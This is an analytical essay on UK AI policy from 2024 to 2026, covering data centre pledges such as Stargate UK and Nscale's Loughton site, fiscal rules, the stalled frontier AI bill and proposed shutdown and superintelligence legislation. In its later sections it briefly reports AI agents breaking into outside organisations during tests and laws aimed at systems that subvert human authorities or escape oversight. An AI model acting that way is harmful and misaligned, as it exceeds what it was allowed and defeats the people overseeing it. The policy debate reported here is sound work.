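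The government promised 5,000 jobs. Even if all of them were permanent, the full £30 billion would create one job for every £6 million invested. If the £10 billion at Blyth alone created all 5,000, the figure would be one for every £2 million. The true number of permanent jobs per pound is probably lower, because promises for data centres usually include construction workers. Data centres are expensive mainly because of their chips and electrical equipment, and they need few staff once they open. Ministers can reasonably argue that cheap and secure computing helps other businesses to grow, but those benefits may appear anywhere in the country, so they are a weak reason for people in Blyth to welcome the building.

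The North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone* reports that in 2026 the authority was still consulting on a prospectus for the zone, asking residents and businesses about its opportunities, risks, and skills and infrastructure needs.

### The pledges of September 2025

Companies made their largest pledges around President Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025, when the two governments also signed the Tech Prosperity Deal. Reuters put the inward investment connected with the visit at £150 billion, of which £31 billion came from technology companies.

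Microsoft's was by far the largest technology pledge. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the company had invested about £2.5 billion around four years earlier and had now added about £23 billion, so most of the money appears to be new. But he said Microsoft plans its investment as a mix of capital spending, on things such as buildings and chips, and operating costs, so the £23 billion should not be read as construction spending alone. Milward described the deal as "helpful in focusing our attention" and placed it in a series of investments over nearly 45 years, which suggests that some of the money would have come to Britain anyway.

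Part of Microsoft's pledge is for data centres. Microsoft (2025) said it was building and planning them in London, the South East and Wales, with more than 1,470 construction jobs at the peak. Google pledged a further £5 billion over two years.

These sums are hard to compare because Microsoft's £23 billion is a multi-year corporate budget, while the £10 billion at Blyth is the cost of a project that ministers had already celebrated. The most prominent new projects, Stargate UK and a supercomputer in Essex, were less certain than either.

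### Stargate UK

Stargate UK was a partnership between OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out computing power. They planned to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain, partly at Cobalt Park. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, potentially rising to 31,000 over time. "Offtake" here means renting the capacity once Nscale has installed it, so OpenAI had promised only to consider becoming a customer.

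OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026 without having rented the chips. A spokesperson told ITPro that the project would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*). By then, nobody had applied for planning permission or begun construction for the project at Cobalt Park.

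The complaint about energy has merit. Industrial electricity in Britain costs roughly four times as much as in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). The growth-zone discount would not start until 2027 and would only partly close that gap.

OpenAI mainly meant copyright when it referred to "regulation". The government had withdrawn its proposal to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to blame British regulation when the rest of Europe had similar copyright problems. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of information technology for the government, thought OpenAI was reducing its risks before selling shares to the public, and the pause might also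 put pressure on ministers. The month before, OpenAI had reportedly dropped plans to expand a data centre in Texas, so British policy cannot be the whole explanation.

In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before the announcement. This suggests the plans were still at an early stage when ministers presented them as an achievement of the state visit. It proves little about OpenAI's intentions, because a company that rents capacity can leave site inspections to its supplier. OpenAI has not cancelled the project, and Verdict reported that its commercial talks with Nscale were continuing.

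### Nscale's site in Loughton

Nscale also planned an AI supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, outside any growth zone. Ministers called it Britain's largest. The project would cost about £2 billion and use 23,040 Nvidia chips, and Microsoft was to take 50 MW of its computing capacity. Nscale first said the supercomputer would be running by the end of 2026.

In March 2026 Guardian reporter Aisha Down visited the site and found a working scaffolding yard. Nscale had said it "confirmed" its investment by buying the land, but official records still showed another company as the owner. The government had also announced a signed £1.9 billion contract with Nscale in a press release. DSIT now admitted there was no such contract, according to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026).

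Ministers had tried to speed up the project. In November 2025 Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, wrote to the chief executive of Epping Forest council to "emphasise our strong support", Capacity reported, citing The Telegraph. He reminded the council that the prime minister had announced the project during the state visit, and stressed its importance to the partnership with the United States. Ministers do not usually send such letters while a council is considering a planning application.

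Electricity turned out to be the larger obstacle. In April the delay was only to the second quarter of 2027, which Verdict attributed to the wait for newer chips and full planning approval. By October UK Power Networks, the local grid company, had reportedly told Nscale that there would not be enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft then withdrew, leaving the site without a publicly known customer.

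Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power. It blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts with Microsoft were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. The two companies still work together in Norway, Portugal and the United States.

The grid shortage was beyond Nscale's control, but ministers could have found out about it earlier. Their rules for growth zones required applicants to provide a letter from the grid operator or a credible plan to generate their own power. Ministers promoted Loughton as a national project without publicly requiring the same evidence for it.

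A smaller Nscale project with Nvidia and the telecoms company BT is going ahead. It is to provide up to 14 MW at three existing BT sites, and has probably survived because these already have buildings and power.

### The government's defence

The Guardian called some of the promised money "phantom investments". DSIT rejected the phrase and said that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since Labour took office. But it also said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Its totals therefore depend on companies' own reports, and companies have good reasons to announce large numbers, especially when seeking planning permission or investors. Nscale announced $2 billion of new funding in the same week as the Guardian's report and was later preparing to sell shares in New York.

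In City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that nobody was claiming to operate "sixty-eight billion or whatever of data centres today". He said the figures were for a pipeline of projects that had to find land, hire people and build before they could open. He also pointed to data centres already running and to work in the North East.

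He was right that large data centres take years to build and that a lack of finished buildings after six months does not show bad faith. But a pipeline is useful evidence only if someone records how much of it is completed, and DSIT was not doing this. Ministers had also presented the totals as proof of success. They had a strong incentive to do so, because the government had little money to spend and announcing private investment costs the Treasury almost nothing.

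### The Sovereign AI Fund

The state's own investments are much smaller. The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, financed by DSIT, launched on 16 April 2026, a week after OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It is the investment arm of the unit that grew out of Clifford's last recommendation, and is meant to build up domestic hardware and data capabilities so that the country depends less on foreign suppliers.

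Narayan defined sovereignty as "strategic leverage", meaning that Britain should own some things that other countries need rather than duplicate every part of the industry. He mentioned chip design, scientific models, specialised start-ups and companies such as Nscale that provide computing power. Being selective is sensible, since the whole fund would cover only a quarter of the cost of the Loughton supercomputer.

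The word "sovereign" also covers very different degrees of independence. Ministers presented Loughton as sovereign infrastructure because Nscale is British, but the chips were to come from Nvidia and the main customer was Microsoft. Microsoft's departure left Nscale with a site but no customer for it.

### Agreements with the frontier developers

Ministers also signed memoranda of understanding with three frontier AI developers. These state an intention to cooperate but aren't legally binding, so they don't require the government to buy anything or the companies to hand over models for testing.

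DSIT and Anthropic signed the first agreement on 14 February 2025, the day ministers renamed the Institute. They agreed to explore how Anthropic's Claude models could improve public services. Anthropic also agreed to work with the Institute on research into the capabilities and security risks of AI.

OpenAI's memorandum followed in July 2025. The company has said the agreement was meant to explore Britain's infrastructure priorities and speed up the adoption of AI. OpenAI and DSIT also agreed to share more technical information with the Institute, so this memorandum, too, combines commercial cooperation with safety work. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK nine months later, it said it was still honouring the memorandum by helping to bring frontier AI into public services.

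The December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind gives more space to science. The company offered British researchers priority access to some of its models and planned an automated laboratory in Britain for discovering new materials. The government's memorandum with the company also covers security, and Google DeepMind signed a separate memorandum with the Institute on safety research.

Putting both subjects in one document has practical advantages. A department that wants to use a model in public services should know how it behaves, and a company may share more with a government that it sees as a partner. But the combination worsened DSIT's conflict of interest between attracting developers and testing their models. A technology secretary who pressed OpenAI on regulation risked losing both the company's investment and the Institute's voluntary access to its models.

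## Fiscal pressure and the Treasury's growth mission

A shortage of money is the simplest explanation for Labour's turn towards growth. The party took office with high public debt and borrowing rules it could expect to meet only narrowly, and it had promised not to raise the main taxes on working people. It therefore needed faster growth, which would bring in more tax at existing rates, and it looked for policies that might achieve this at little public cost. Promoting AI seemed to be one, since private companies would pay for most of the data centres. If this account is right, ministers may have worried about frontier AI as much as Sunak did but needed its benefits more urgently.

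According to Global Government Forum's *'Global race of our lives'* (2025), the Treasury led the growth mission, the first of Labour's five, and the government aimed for the highest sustained growth in the G7.

### A small margin for error

Labour's main borrowing rule requires taxes and other income to cover day-to-day spending by the financial year 2029-30. The government may borrow to invest, for example in roads or supercomputers. A second rule requires a broad measure of public debt to be falling as a share of the economy in the same year. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent public body, forecasts whether the government will meet these rules. "Fiscal headroom" is the margin by which the OBR expects the government to meet the main rule.

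The OBR has published five forecasts since the election. The last column gives the yearly growth in productivity (output per hour worked) that it expected by the end of each forecast period.

| Forecast | Headroom in 2029-30 | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About £10 billion | About 1.3% |
| March 2025 | About £10 billion | 1.3% |
| November 2025 | £22 billion | 1.0% |
| March 2026 | £24 billion surplus, not formally tested | 1.0% |
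| October 2026 | £15 billion | 1.1% |

Ministers had decided that the OBR should assess compliance with the fiscal rules only once a year, at the autumn Budget. The OBR's March *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) therefore forecasts a surplus but does not assess whether the government is meeting the rules.

Even the larger figures leave little room for error. Earlier chancellors kept an average of £29 billion of headroom, according to the OBR's November 2025 *Economic and fiscal outlook*. The OBR's borrowing forecasts typically differed from the result four years later by £54 billion. With £22 billion of headroom, the government had only a 59% chance of meeting its main fiscal rule.

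Much of the fiscal pressure comes from government debt. The OBR's October 2026 *Economic and fiscal outlook* shows that British government debt rose from 38% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2006 to 93% in 2026. No other G7 country had a larger increase. Interest payments rose from £39 billion in 2019-20 to £109 billion in 2025-26.

Weak productivity growth made the debt harder to sustain. *Trend setters*, from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, noted that productivity had grown by only 0.1% a year since the pandemic. At the time, the OBR assumed that growth would recover to about 1.25%, well above most other forecasts. It had already cut its assumption repeatedly, including by 0.6 percentage points in November 2017. In March 2025 the OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* acknowledged that its past forecasts had been too optimistic and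 modelled a case in which the weakness continued. Reeves therefore had good reason to expect the downgrade that came eight months later.

Reluctance to raise taxes is the weakest part of the fiscal explanation, because Labour raised them anyway. In October 2024 Reeves increased employers' National Insurance. In November 2025 she announced further tax rises worth £26 billion a year by 2029-30, through many smaller measures and a freeze on the income levels at which people start to pay higher rates, which raises money as wages grow. The OBR expected the tax take to reach a record 38% of GDP.

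Without the measures in that Budget, headroom would have fallen to £4 billion. The Treasury restored it almost entirely through taxation, and the OBR judged that the Budget's policies would have no significant effect on output by 2030. Growth may have become more attractive because each tax rise made the next one harder to defend.

### What extra growth is worth

A larger economy brings in more tax without a change in tax rates. Businesses hire more people or pay them more, workers pay more income tax and spend more, and companies pay tax on higher profits, as the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025) explains. A rough calculation shows how much this matters to a chancellor with little headroom. Suppose that AI raised annual growth by 0.1 percentage points for five years, in an economy of about £3 trillion where the government collects 38p in tax from each pound of output:

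- the economy would be about 0.5% larger after five years (0.1 × 5)
- 0.5% of £3 trillion is £15 billion of extra output a year
- 38% of £15 billion is about £5.7 billion of extra revenue a year

When Labour published the Action Plan in January 2025, the target year for the borrowing rules was about five years away and headroom was about £10 billion. An improvement in growth too small for most people to notice would have added £5.7 billion, increasing that headroom by more than half. The same amount would be about a quarter of the headroom in November 2025.

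The OBR's own estimates are similar. It calculated that its cut of 0.3 percentage points to forecast productivity growth could, on its own, have reduced revenue by £16 billion in 2029-30, or about £5 billion for each tenth of a point. City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* reported before the November Budget that a downgrade of 0.1 points could eliminate Reeves's £9.9 billion of headroom. That estimate was probably too high, since it implies about twice the effect the OBR calculated for revenue.

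The benefit also depends on who receives the extra income. The OBR estimates that the government collects about 40% of additional income from work in tax, but only about 17% of additional company profits. The £15 billion in the example would yield about £6 billion if it all went to workers, but about £2.6 billion if companies kept it all as profit. A technology that replaced workers and enriched its owners could therefore raise output while adding much less to tax revenue, especially if the profits went to American suppliers.

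### How much growth AI might bring

Official estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. In its October 2026 forecast, the OBR assumed AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the end of the decade or soon after. A year earlier, it had thought the gain could reach 0.8 points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). Most of that gain would come in the second half of that ten-year period, after the next election is due.

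In November 2025 the OBR also modelled more extreme cases. If productivity growth reached 1.5%, partly because AI turned out better than expected, the government's surplus against its main fiscal rule would be £59 billion instead of £22 billion. If productivity grew by only 0.5% a year, close to its record over the previous 15 years, the government would miss the rule by £6 billion. The extra surplus in the optimistic case was larger than all the tax rises in that Budget combined, which helps to explain why a chancellor would take an interest in AI even if she thought success unlikely.

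There is still little evidence of which case is closer to the truth. In an official survey in September 2026, 30% of businesses said they used at least one kind of AI, double the share two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication had been growing by 7.6% a year since late 2024, compared with 5.6% before the pandemic. But growth had also accelerated in hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably had little effect so far, and had slowed in finance and insurance. The OBR did not credit AI with the recent improvement.

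A chancellor cannot simply adopt the more hopeful estimate. In September 2025 an MP asked whether Reeves assumed higher productivity from AI in her economic modelling. In a written answer, the Treasury minister Emma Reynolds listed the government's AI policies but said that assessing the economic outlook was the OBR's responsibility. Four days later, in another written answer, her colleague Lucy Rigby cited the OBR's view that faster productivity growth could significantly improve the public finances. Treasury ministers saw the connection between AI and their budget problem, but knew that AI would give them more money to spend under the rules only if the OBR was persuaded that it would raise productivity.

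The OBR's central forecast already includes some benefit from AI, so only a larger or earlier gain would add to headroom. Meanwhile, the OBR notes that some commentators attribute rising interest rates on government debt partly to AI investment competing for finance. A one percentage point increase in those rates would add about £16 billion a year to British borrowing, nearly three times the revenue in the example above.

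AI was therefore a poor way to meet a borrowing rule that applies in 2029-30. It made more sense as a long-term bet on avoiding repeated tax rises, or as a hopeful message to voters and investors. Fiscal pressure could produce either motive, but neither required ministers to act quickly.

### The cancelled supercomputer

Labour's first large decision on AI spending was a cut. Less than two weeks after Kyle commissioned Clifford's plan on 26 July 2024, the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* broke the news that ministers had shelved £1.3 billion of spending promised by the Conservatives. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, able to perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, the public computing network that Clifford would soon propose to expand twentyfold.

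The government kept a separate £300 million for public computing through the AI Research Resource, because that money was already in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. But the Edinburgh machine would have been 50 times as powerful as the country's leading system, and scientists in many fields had expected to use it.

ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government* reported that DSIT blamed the Conservatives for "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" and called the cancellation "essential to restore economic stability". Reeves had just announced that her predecessors had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances. Even if the government had planned to spend the whole £1.3 billion in one year, cancelling it would have closed only about 6% of that gap.

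Kyle was still defending the decision in November. He told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated money to it, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). He also complained about having to apologise for pausing it.

He had a point about the accounts. A minister can announce a project without securing a budget for it, and a successor must then find the money or take the blame. But it was misleading to say that the project did not exist. Times Higher Education reported that the university had already built a £31 million facility for the computer, and researchers had planned around the government's public promise.

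The promise had changed several times. In March 2023 the Conservatives announced £900 million for the supercomputer and the AI Research Resource together. By the election the total promised for the two had reached £1.6 billion. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, argued that Britain needed a long-term plan that would survive changes of government. Their criticism applies to both parties, since the Conservatives announced more than they had funded and Labour cancelled the plans before deciding what should replace them.

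The timing of the cut suggests that ministers did not come to power already convinced that computing was the route to growth. They commissioned a plan to find out how AI could help the economy, but withdrew money from computing, one of AI's main ingredients, before the adviser had reported. The Treasury put its immediate need to control spending ahead of a possible benefit years later.

Five months later ministers accepted Clifford's twentyfold target for public computing. They also extended the life of Archer2, the existing national machine in Edinburgh, until November 2026. They still did not commit to an exascale computer, and techUK criticised the omission. Ministers later revived the plan for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

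Clifford's advice probably made computing easier to defend inside government, because the Treasury could now treat it as part of the growth mission instead of an inherited cost. Private investment also mattered, because it could make public spending look like a modest contribution to a much larger programme. By January 2025 the government was citing more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres announced since the election, almost twenty times the amount it had cut.

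### AI in the 2025 spending review

The 2025 spending review gave DSIT money it had lacked when it replied to Clifford. The review funded the National Data Library and the Institute. In September that year, Reynolds told MPs that the government had also funded the twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource.

Adding these sums to the £2 billion for public computing and the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million would be unwise, because governments often count the same money under more than one heading. But the £2 billion alone was more than the £1.3 billion Labour had withdrawn in 2024, so the government could find money for computing once it had decided that computing was a priority.

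The entire commitment to public computing, spread over several years, cost about £2 billion, roughly what Britain spends on debt interest each week. Although the programme was large for DSIT, it was a cheap way for the Treasury to support an industry that ministers hoped would attract tens of billions of pounds from elsewhere.

The borrowing rules may also have affected what the government chose to buy. Spending on supercomputers is mostly investment, which does not count towards the main rule, whereas the salaries of regulators and researchers do. This may help explain why ministers promised £2 billion for computing but set up a fund of only £3.6 million for regulators' AI expertise. Money borrowed to buy the computers still adds to the debt and to future interest payments.

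Later spending reviews may be less generous. Since the Treasury set the 2025 budgets, higher inflation has reduced their real value by £7 billion a year, according to the OBR. The government also plans to cut departments' spending from 21.5% of GDP in 2026-27 to 20% in 2031-32, while keeping commitments on health, defence and schools. Other areas would need an extra £11 billion in 2031-32 to avoid real cuts to their day-to-day budgets after 2028-29, and AI programmes will have to compete with them for the remaining money.

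### Where the explanation fits and where it fails

Fiscal pressure is a good explanation for Labour's pattern of spending. In its first weeks the government cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer. It asked private companies to build most of the new capacity, and announced measures that cost the Treasury little, such as faster planning decisions. It kept the Institute, whose £240 million settlement in the spending review was less than a third of what the supercomputer would have cost. Testing models takes skilled staff and some computing power, but the developers bear the enormous cost of building them. Closing the Institute would save little and would give up one of the few parts of AI policy in which Britain was a recognised leader.

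The timing fits the fiscal explanation less well. Labour had made growth its first mission before it took office, and Kyle commissioned the Action Plan three months before the OBR published its first forecast under the new government. Ministers also kept pushing for growth after headroom more than doubled in November 2025, though they should have eased off a little if headroom had determined how hard they pushed. They announced two AI growth zones in Wales that month and another in Lanarkshire in January.

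In October 2026 the government's headroom under its main fiscal rule fell to £15 billion after energy prices and interest rates rose. This was less than it had under Starmer the previous autumn, although the OBR's *Headline news* (2026) reported that borrowing in the first seven months of the financial year was £7.3 billion lower than a year before. Despite having less headroom, the government was talking more about AI safety than it had the previous autumn, and in November Burnham put it at the head of Britain's G20 plans.

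Even £22 billion was below the historical average, so it is reasonable to argue that money was tight throughout and that changes of a few billion pounds made little difference. But a roughly constant pressure cannot explain why policy changed under Burnham. Diplomacy on AI safety is cheap, so Burnham did not need more money to pursue it, and Starmer's government could have afforded to do more on safety if it had wanted to.

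The delay to the frontier AI bill is the hardest part of the shift to explain by a shortage of money. The bill would have applied to a few large, mostly American companies, which would have paid most of the cost of complying. The government would have needed officials to write and enforce it, and perhaps a somewhat larger Institute, but these would have cost a tiny amount compared with the £2 billion for computing.

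The Treasury's shortage of money could have influenced the bill indirectly. The less a government can spend, the more it depends on private investment, and the more reason it has to fear rules that might drive investors away. But Kyle had argued in July 2024 that legislation would help investment by ending uncertainty. Whether he was right depended on what ministers expected AI companies and the American government to do if Britain passed the law, not on how much the Treasury could spend.

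## Why the promised law on frontier AI did not come

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim in general terms, but ministers did not list an AI bill for that session of Parliament. In December 2025, a Labour contributor's LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, reminded ministers of the manifesto's exact wording. A year later, they had still not introduced a bill.

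### What the bill would have done

Ministers have not published a draft of the frontier AI bill, so descriptions of it come from the press. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, Labour first planned a short bill on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. Developers would have had to submit these models to the Institute for testing.

The bill would have turned the voluntary arrangement made at Bletchley into a legal duty, so a company that withheld a new model from the Institute would have been breaking the law. The bill would also have given the Institute the statutory remit that Kyle had promised it.

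The plan was still modest. Mediafax did not mention any power for the Institute to block a release, so companies might have been free to ignore its findings. The largest developers would have had little new work, since most had already agreed to testing. But they could reasonably have worried about a legal duty to give unreleased products to a foreign government, particularly if other countries then demanded the same.

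### How the bill slipped

In January 2025 the government still seemed ready to act. Replying to a House of Commons committee, it agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The spring deadline it had set in its reply to Clifford passed without a consultation.

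Mediafax reported that the government had delayed the narrow bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, because it did not want to discourage investment in AI. The report named no official as its source, so it is weaker evidence than a minister's own statement, though ministers seldom admit such motives in public. The wish to stay in line with Washington is also hard to separate from the wish for investment, since ministers were seeking investment from the same American developers that the law would regulate.

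The second delay came in June 2025, when Kyle was planning a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament that would cover copyright as well as the safety of powerful models. That session did not begin until May 2026, so this decision alone delayed the law by at least eleven months.

Ministers' language was also changing. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers. In her reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), junior technology minister Feryal Clark called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said the government believed existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A hospital regulator, for example, would check an AI tool used in hospitals, but nobody would regulate the general-purpose model underneath it. The word "most" allowed for frontier models to be treated differently,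 which had been the government's main point six months earlier.

The new session opened in May 2026 without a frontier AI bill. According to commentary that autumn on Mondaq, a website that republishes lawyers' articles, there was still no movement under Burnham, and the next King's Speech was not expected until late 2027 at the earliest. Ministers can introduce a bill partway through a session, but if they wait for the next speech, the law will come more than three years after the election at which Labour promised it.

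The explanations for this third delay differ from the earlier ones. The LabourList contributor blamed "competing priorities". Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (October 2026) that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. By December, ministers had a new public position of seeking international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

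Each reason ministers gave was plausible on its own, but the reasons kept changing and the bill still did not come. This suggests that it never had a minister powerful enough, or committed enough, to push it through.

### The copyright dispute

The government had proposed to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush were among the musicians who objected, partly because songwriters would have to act to protect their own songs.

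The argument peaked over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The House of Lords voted to make AI companies declare whether they had used copyrighted material. The government rejected this, and the bill passed back and forth between the two Houses. Kyle offered economic and technical assessments and a cross-party parliamentary group on AI and copyright.

Promising to deal with copyright in a later AI bill probably helped ministers get the data bill passed, but it also tied legislation on testing frontier models to a much harder problem. A testing duty would affect a few companies, most of which already accepted testing in principle. Copyright set the technology industry against musicians, authors and publishers, and any settlement would cost one side a lot of money. A bill covering both could progress only as fast as the copyright talks.

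Those talks were slow. Ministers withdrew the opt-out proposal, but one peer complained in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 that the problem "continues to be kicked down the road" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The narrow bill on testing did not cover copyright, so copyright cannot explain the first delay. It is a better explanation for the second, but ministers could still have passed the testing bill and dealt with copyright separately. They chose to combine the two, so they were evidently in no hurry to make testing compulsory.

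### What depends on goodwill

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* set out the consequences of having no law on frontier AI. Seven of the committee's eleven MPs were Labour, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

The MPs praised the Institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee three things:

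- access to new models before their release
- disclosure of incidents
- action by a company when its own safety assessment differs from the public one

The committee identified ten gaps in British rules. Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable, and no independent body has to verify companies' safety claims. Developers don't have to report serious incidents or show evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The government cannot order a company to restrict or halt a dangerous model. The MPs also wanted controls on how companies use models internally before release, which matters because some of the worst recent incidents happened during companies' own testing.

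Labour's narrow bill, as Mediafax described it, would clearly have filled only one of the gaps on the committee's list, the lack of a legal right to test models. It might also have helped with a second, the lack of evidence before release. Most of the list would have remained even if the bill had passed on time, although in practice the Institute needs access to a model before it can assess it.

The Institute has no legal remedy when a developer refuses to let it test a model. Anthropic did not submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the Institute before release, Mondaq reported. The company may not have had a free choice because, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from such models. In October 2026 Narayan announced that the Institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

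A British testing law would have helped if a company were unwilling to share a model, but much less if the American government objected. If the American government forbade a developer to share a model and British law required it, the developer might be able to obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. The episode still showed how fragile the voluntary system was, because the Institute lost and regained access to models without Parliament having any say.

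Burnham did not change this when he turned to AI safety at the end of November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the Institute.

### Pressure for a law

The public seems to want the state to have stronger powers over AI. In a survey by two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of respondents said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. Most also thought the state, and not only private companies, should be responsible for safety. People readily support safety powers when a question does not mention the drawbacks, so the result does not prove that voters would accept slower access to new products. But support was high, and it was for a stronger power than any Labour was planning.

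Support in Parliament also grew. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against "superintelligence", AI that is smarter than humans. In July 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put the number of supporters at over 125. During the Lords debate in June, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

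On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator, citing the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. Its concerns went well beyond the few developers covered by Labour's manifesto promise, and its proposal would reverse the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. The committee therefore added to the pressure for a law but did not make it clearer what kind of law ministers should write first.

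#### The "kill switch"

Sobel worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from attack. Under the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, ministers could make regulations allowing them to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy, in an "AI security or operational emergency". More than ten MPs from different parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Members of the Lords later proposed similar powers.

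The government rejected the idea. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

The amendment was mainly about data centres in Britain. A power to shut them down would not reach a model running in California or one that anybody can download, but this is a weak objection to having the power in Britain. It would not make the world safe from AI, but it could stop a particular attack or an out-of-control system on British soil. The government was trying to bring many more data centres to Britain, which made the question more pressing. It also gave ministers a reason to avoid the question, since investors may hesitate to spend billions of pounds on a building that a minister can shut down.

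#### Sobel's bill

Sobel went further in September 2026 with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in Britain. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and other inputs that could help build such systems, and would commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

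The bill's definition of superintelligence covers a system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. Defining it by capability avoids an arbitrary limit on computing power, which new techniques would soon make obsolete. But officials would have to judge whether a system had these abilities before it was finished, because a ban after that might be too late. Much of the bill's practical effect would therefore depend on how ministers defined and policed precursors to superintelligence.

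Sobel's bill was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills seldom become law because Parliament gives them little time. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government made clear that it would not support it but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament set the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Without government support the bill had almost no chance of becoming law, and on 18 November the business committee still found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

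ControlAI was behind the parliamentarians' statement, the shutdown amendment and Sobel's bill, so these are not three independent signs of concern. The two committees and a Commons debate on 19 November are better evidence that the worry had spread. Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru led the debate and argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

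### A cyber law as a substitute

Ministers had one bill before Parliament that they could adapt, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy suppliers, to protect their computer networks. Twelve regulators enforce these rules, each in its own sector, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the bill had finished its committee stage in the Commons by February 2026 and reached the Lords in June.

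The government did not at first intend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a law on AI. In January 2026 Narayan defended the bill's "tight" scope, saying it should concentrate on services whose failure would pose an imminent threat to life (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*).

That changed after AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer of 2026. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised amendments on serious AI incidents and near misses. A week later the government tabled a clause to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. After consulting industry, ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation (regulations made under an act), according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves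 to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Accounts of the clause differ sharply. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. In her reading, the law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. She also complained that Parliament would have almost no time to examine such a large change.

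Jack Miller's LBC article, *Cyber security*, described a much narrower power, saying the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith may be right about what later regulations could allow, but since the minister could not give an example, he probably had no detailed plan for using the clause against developers.

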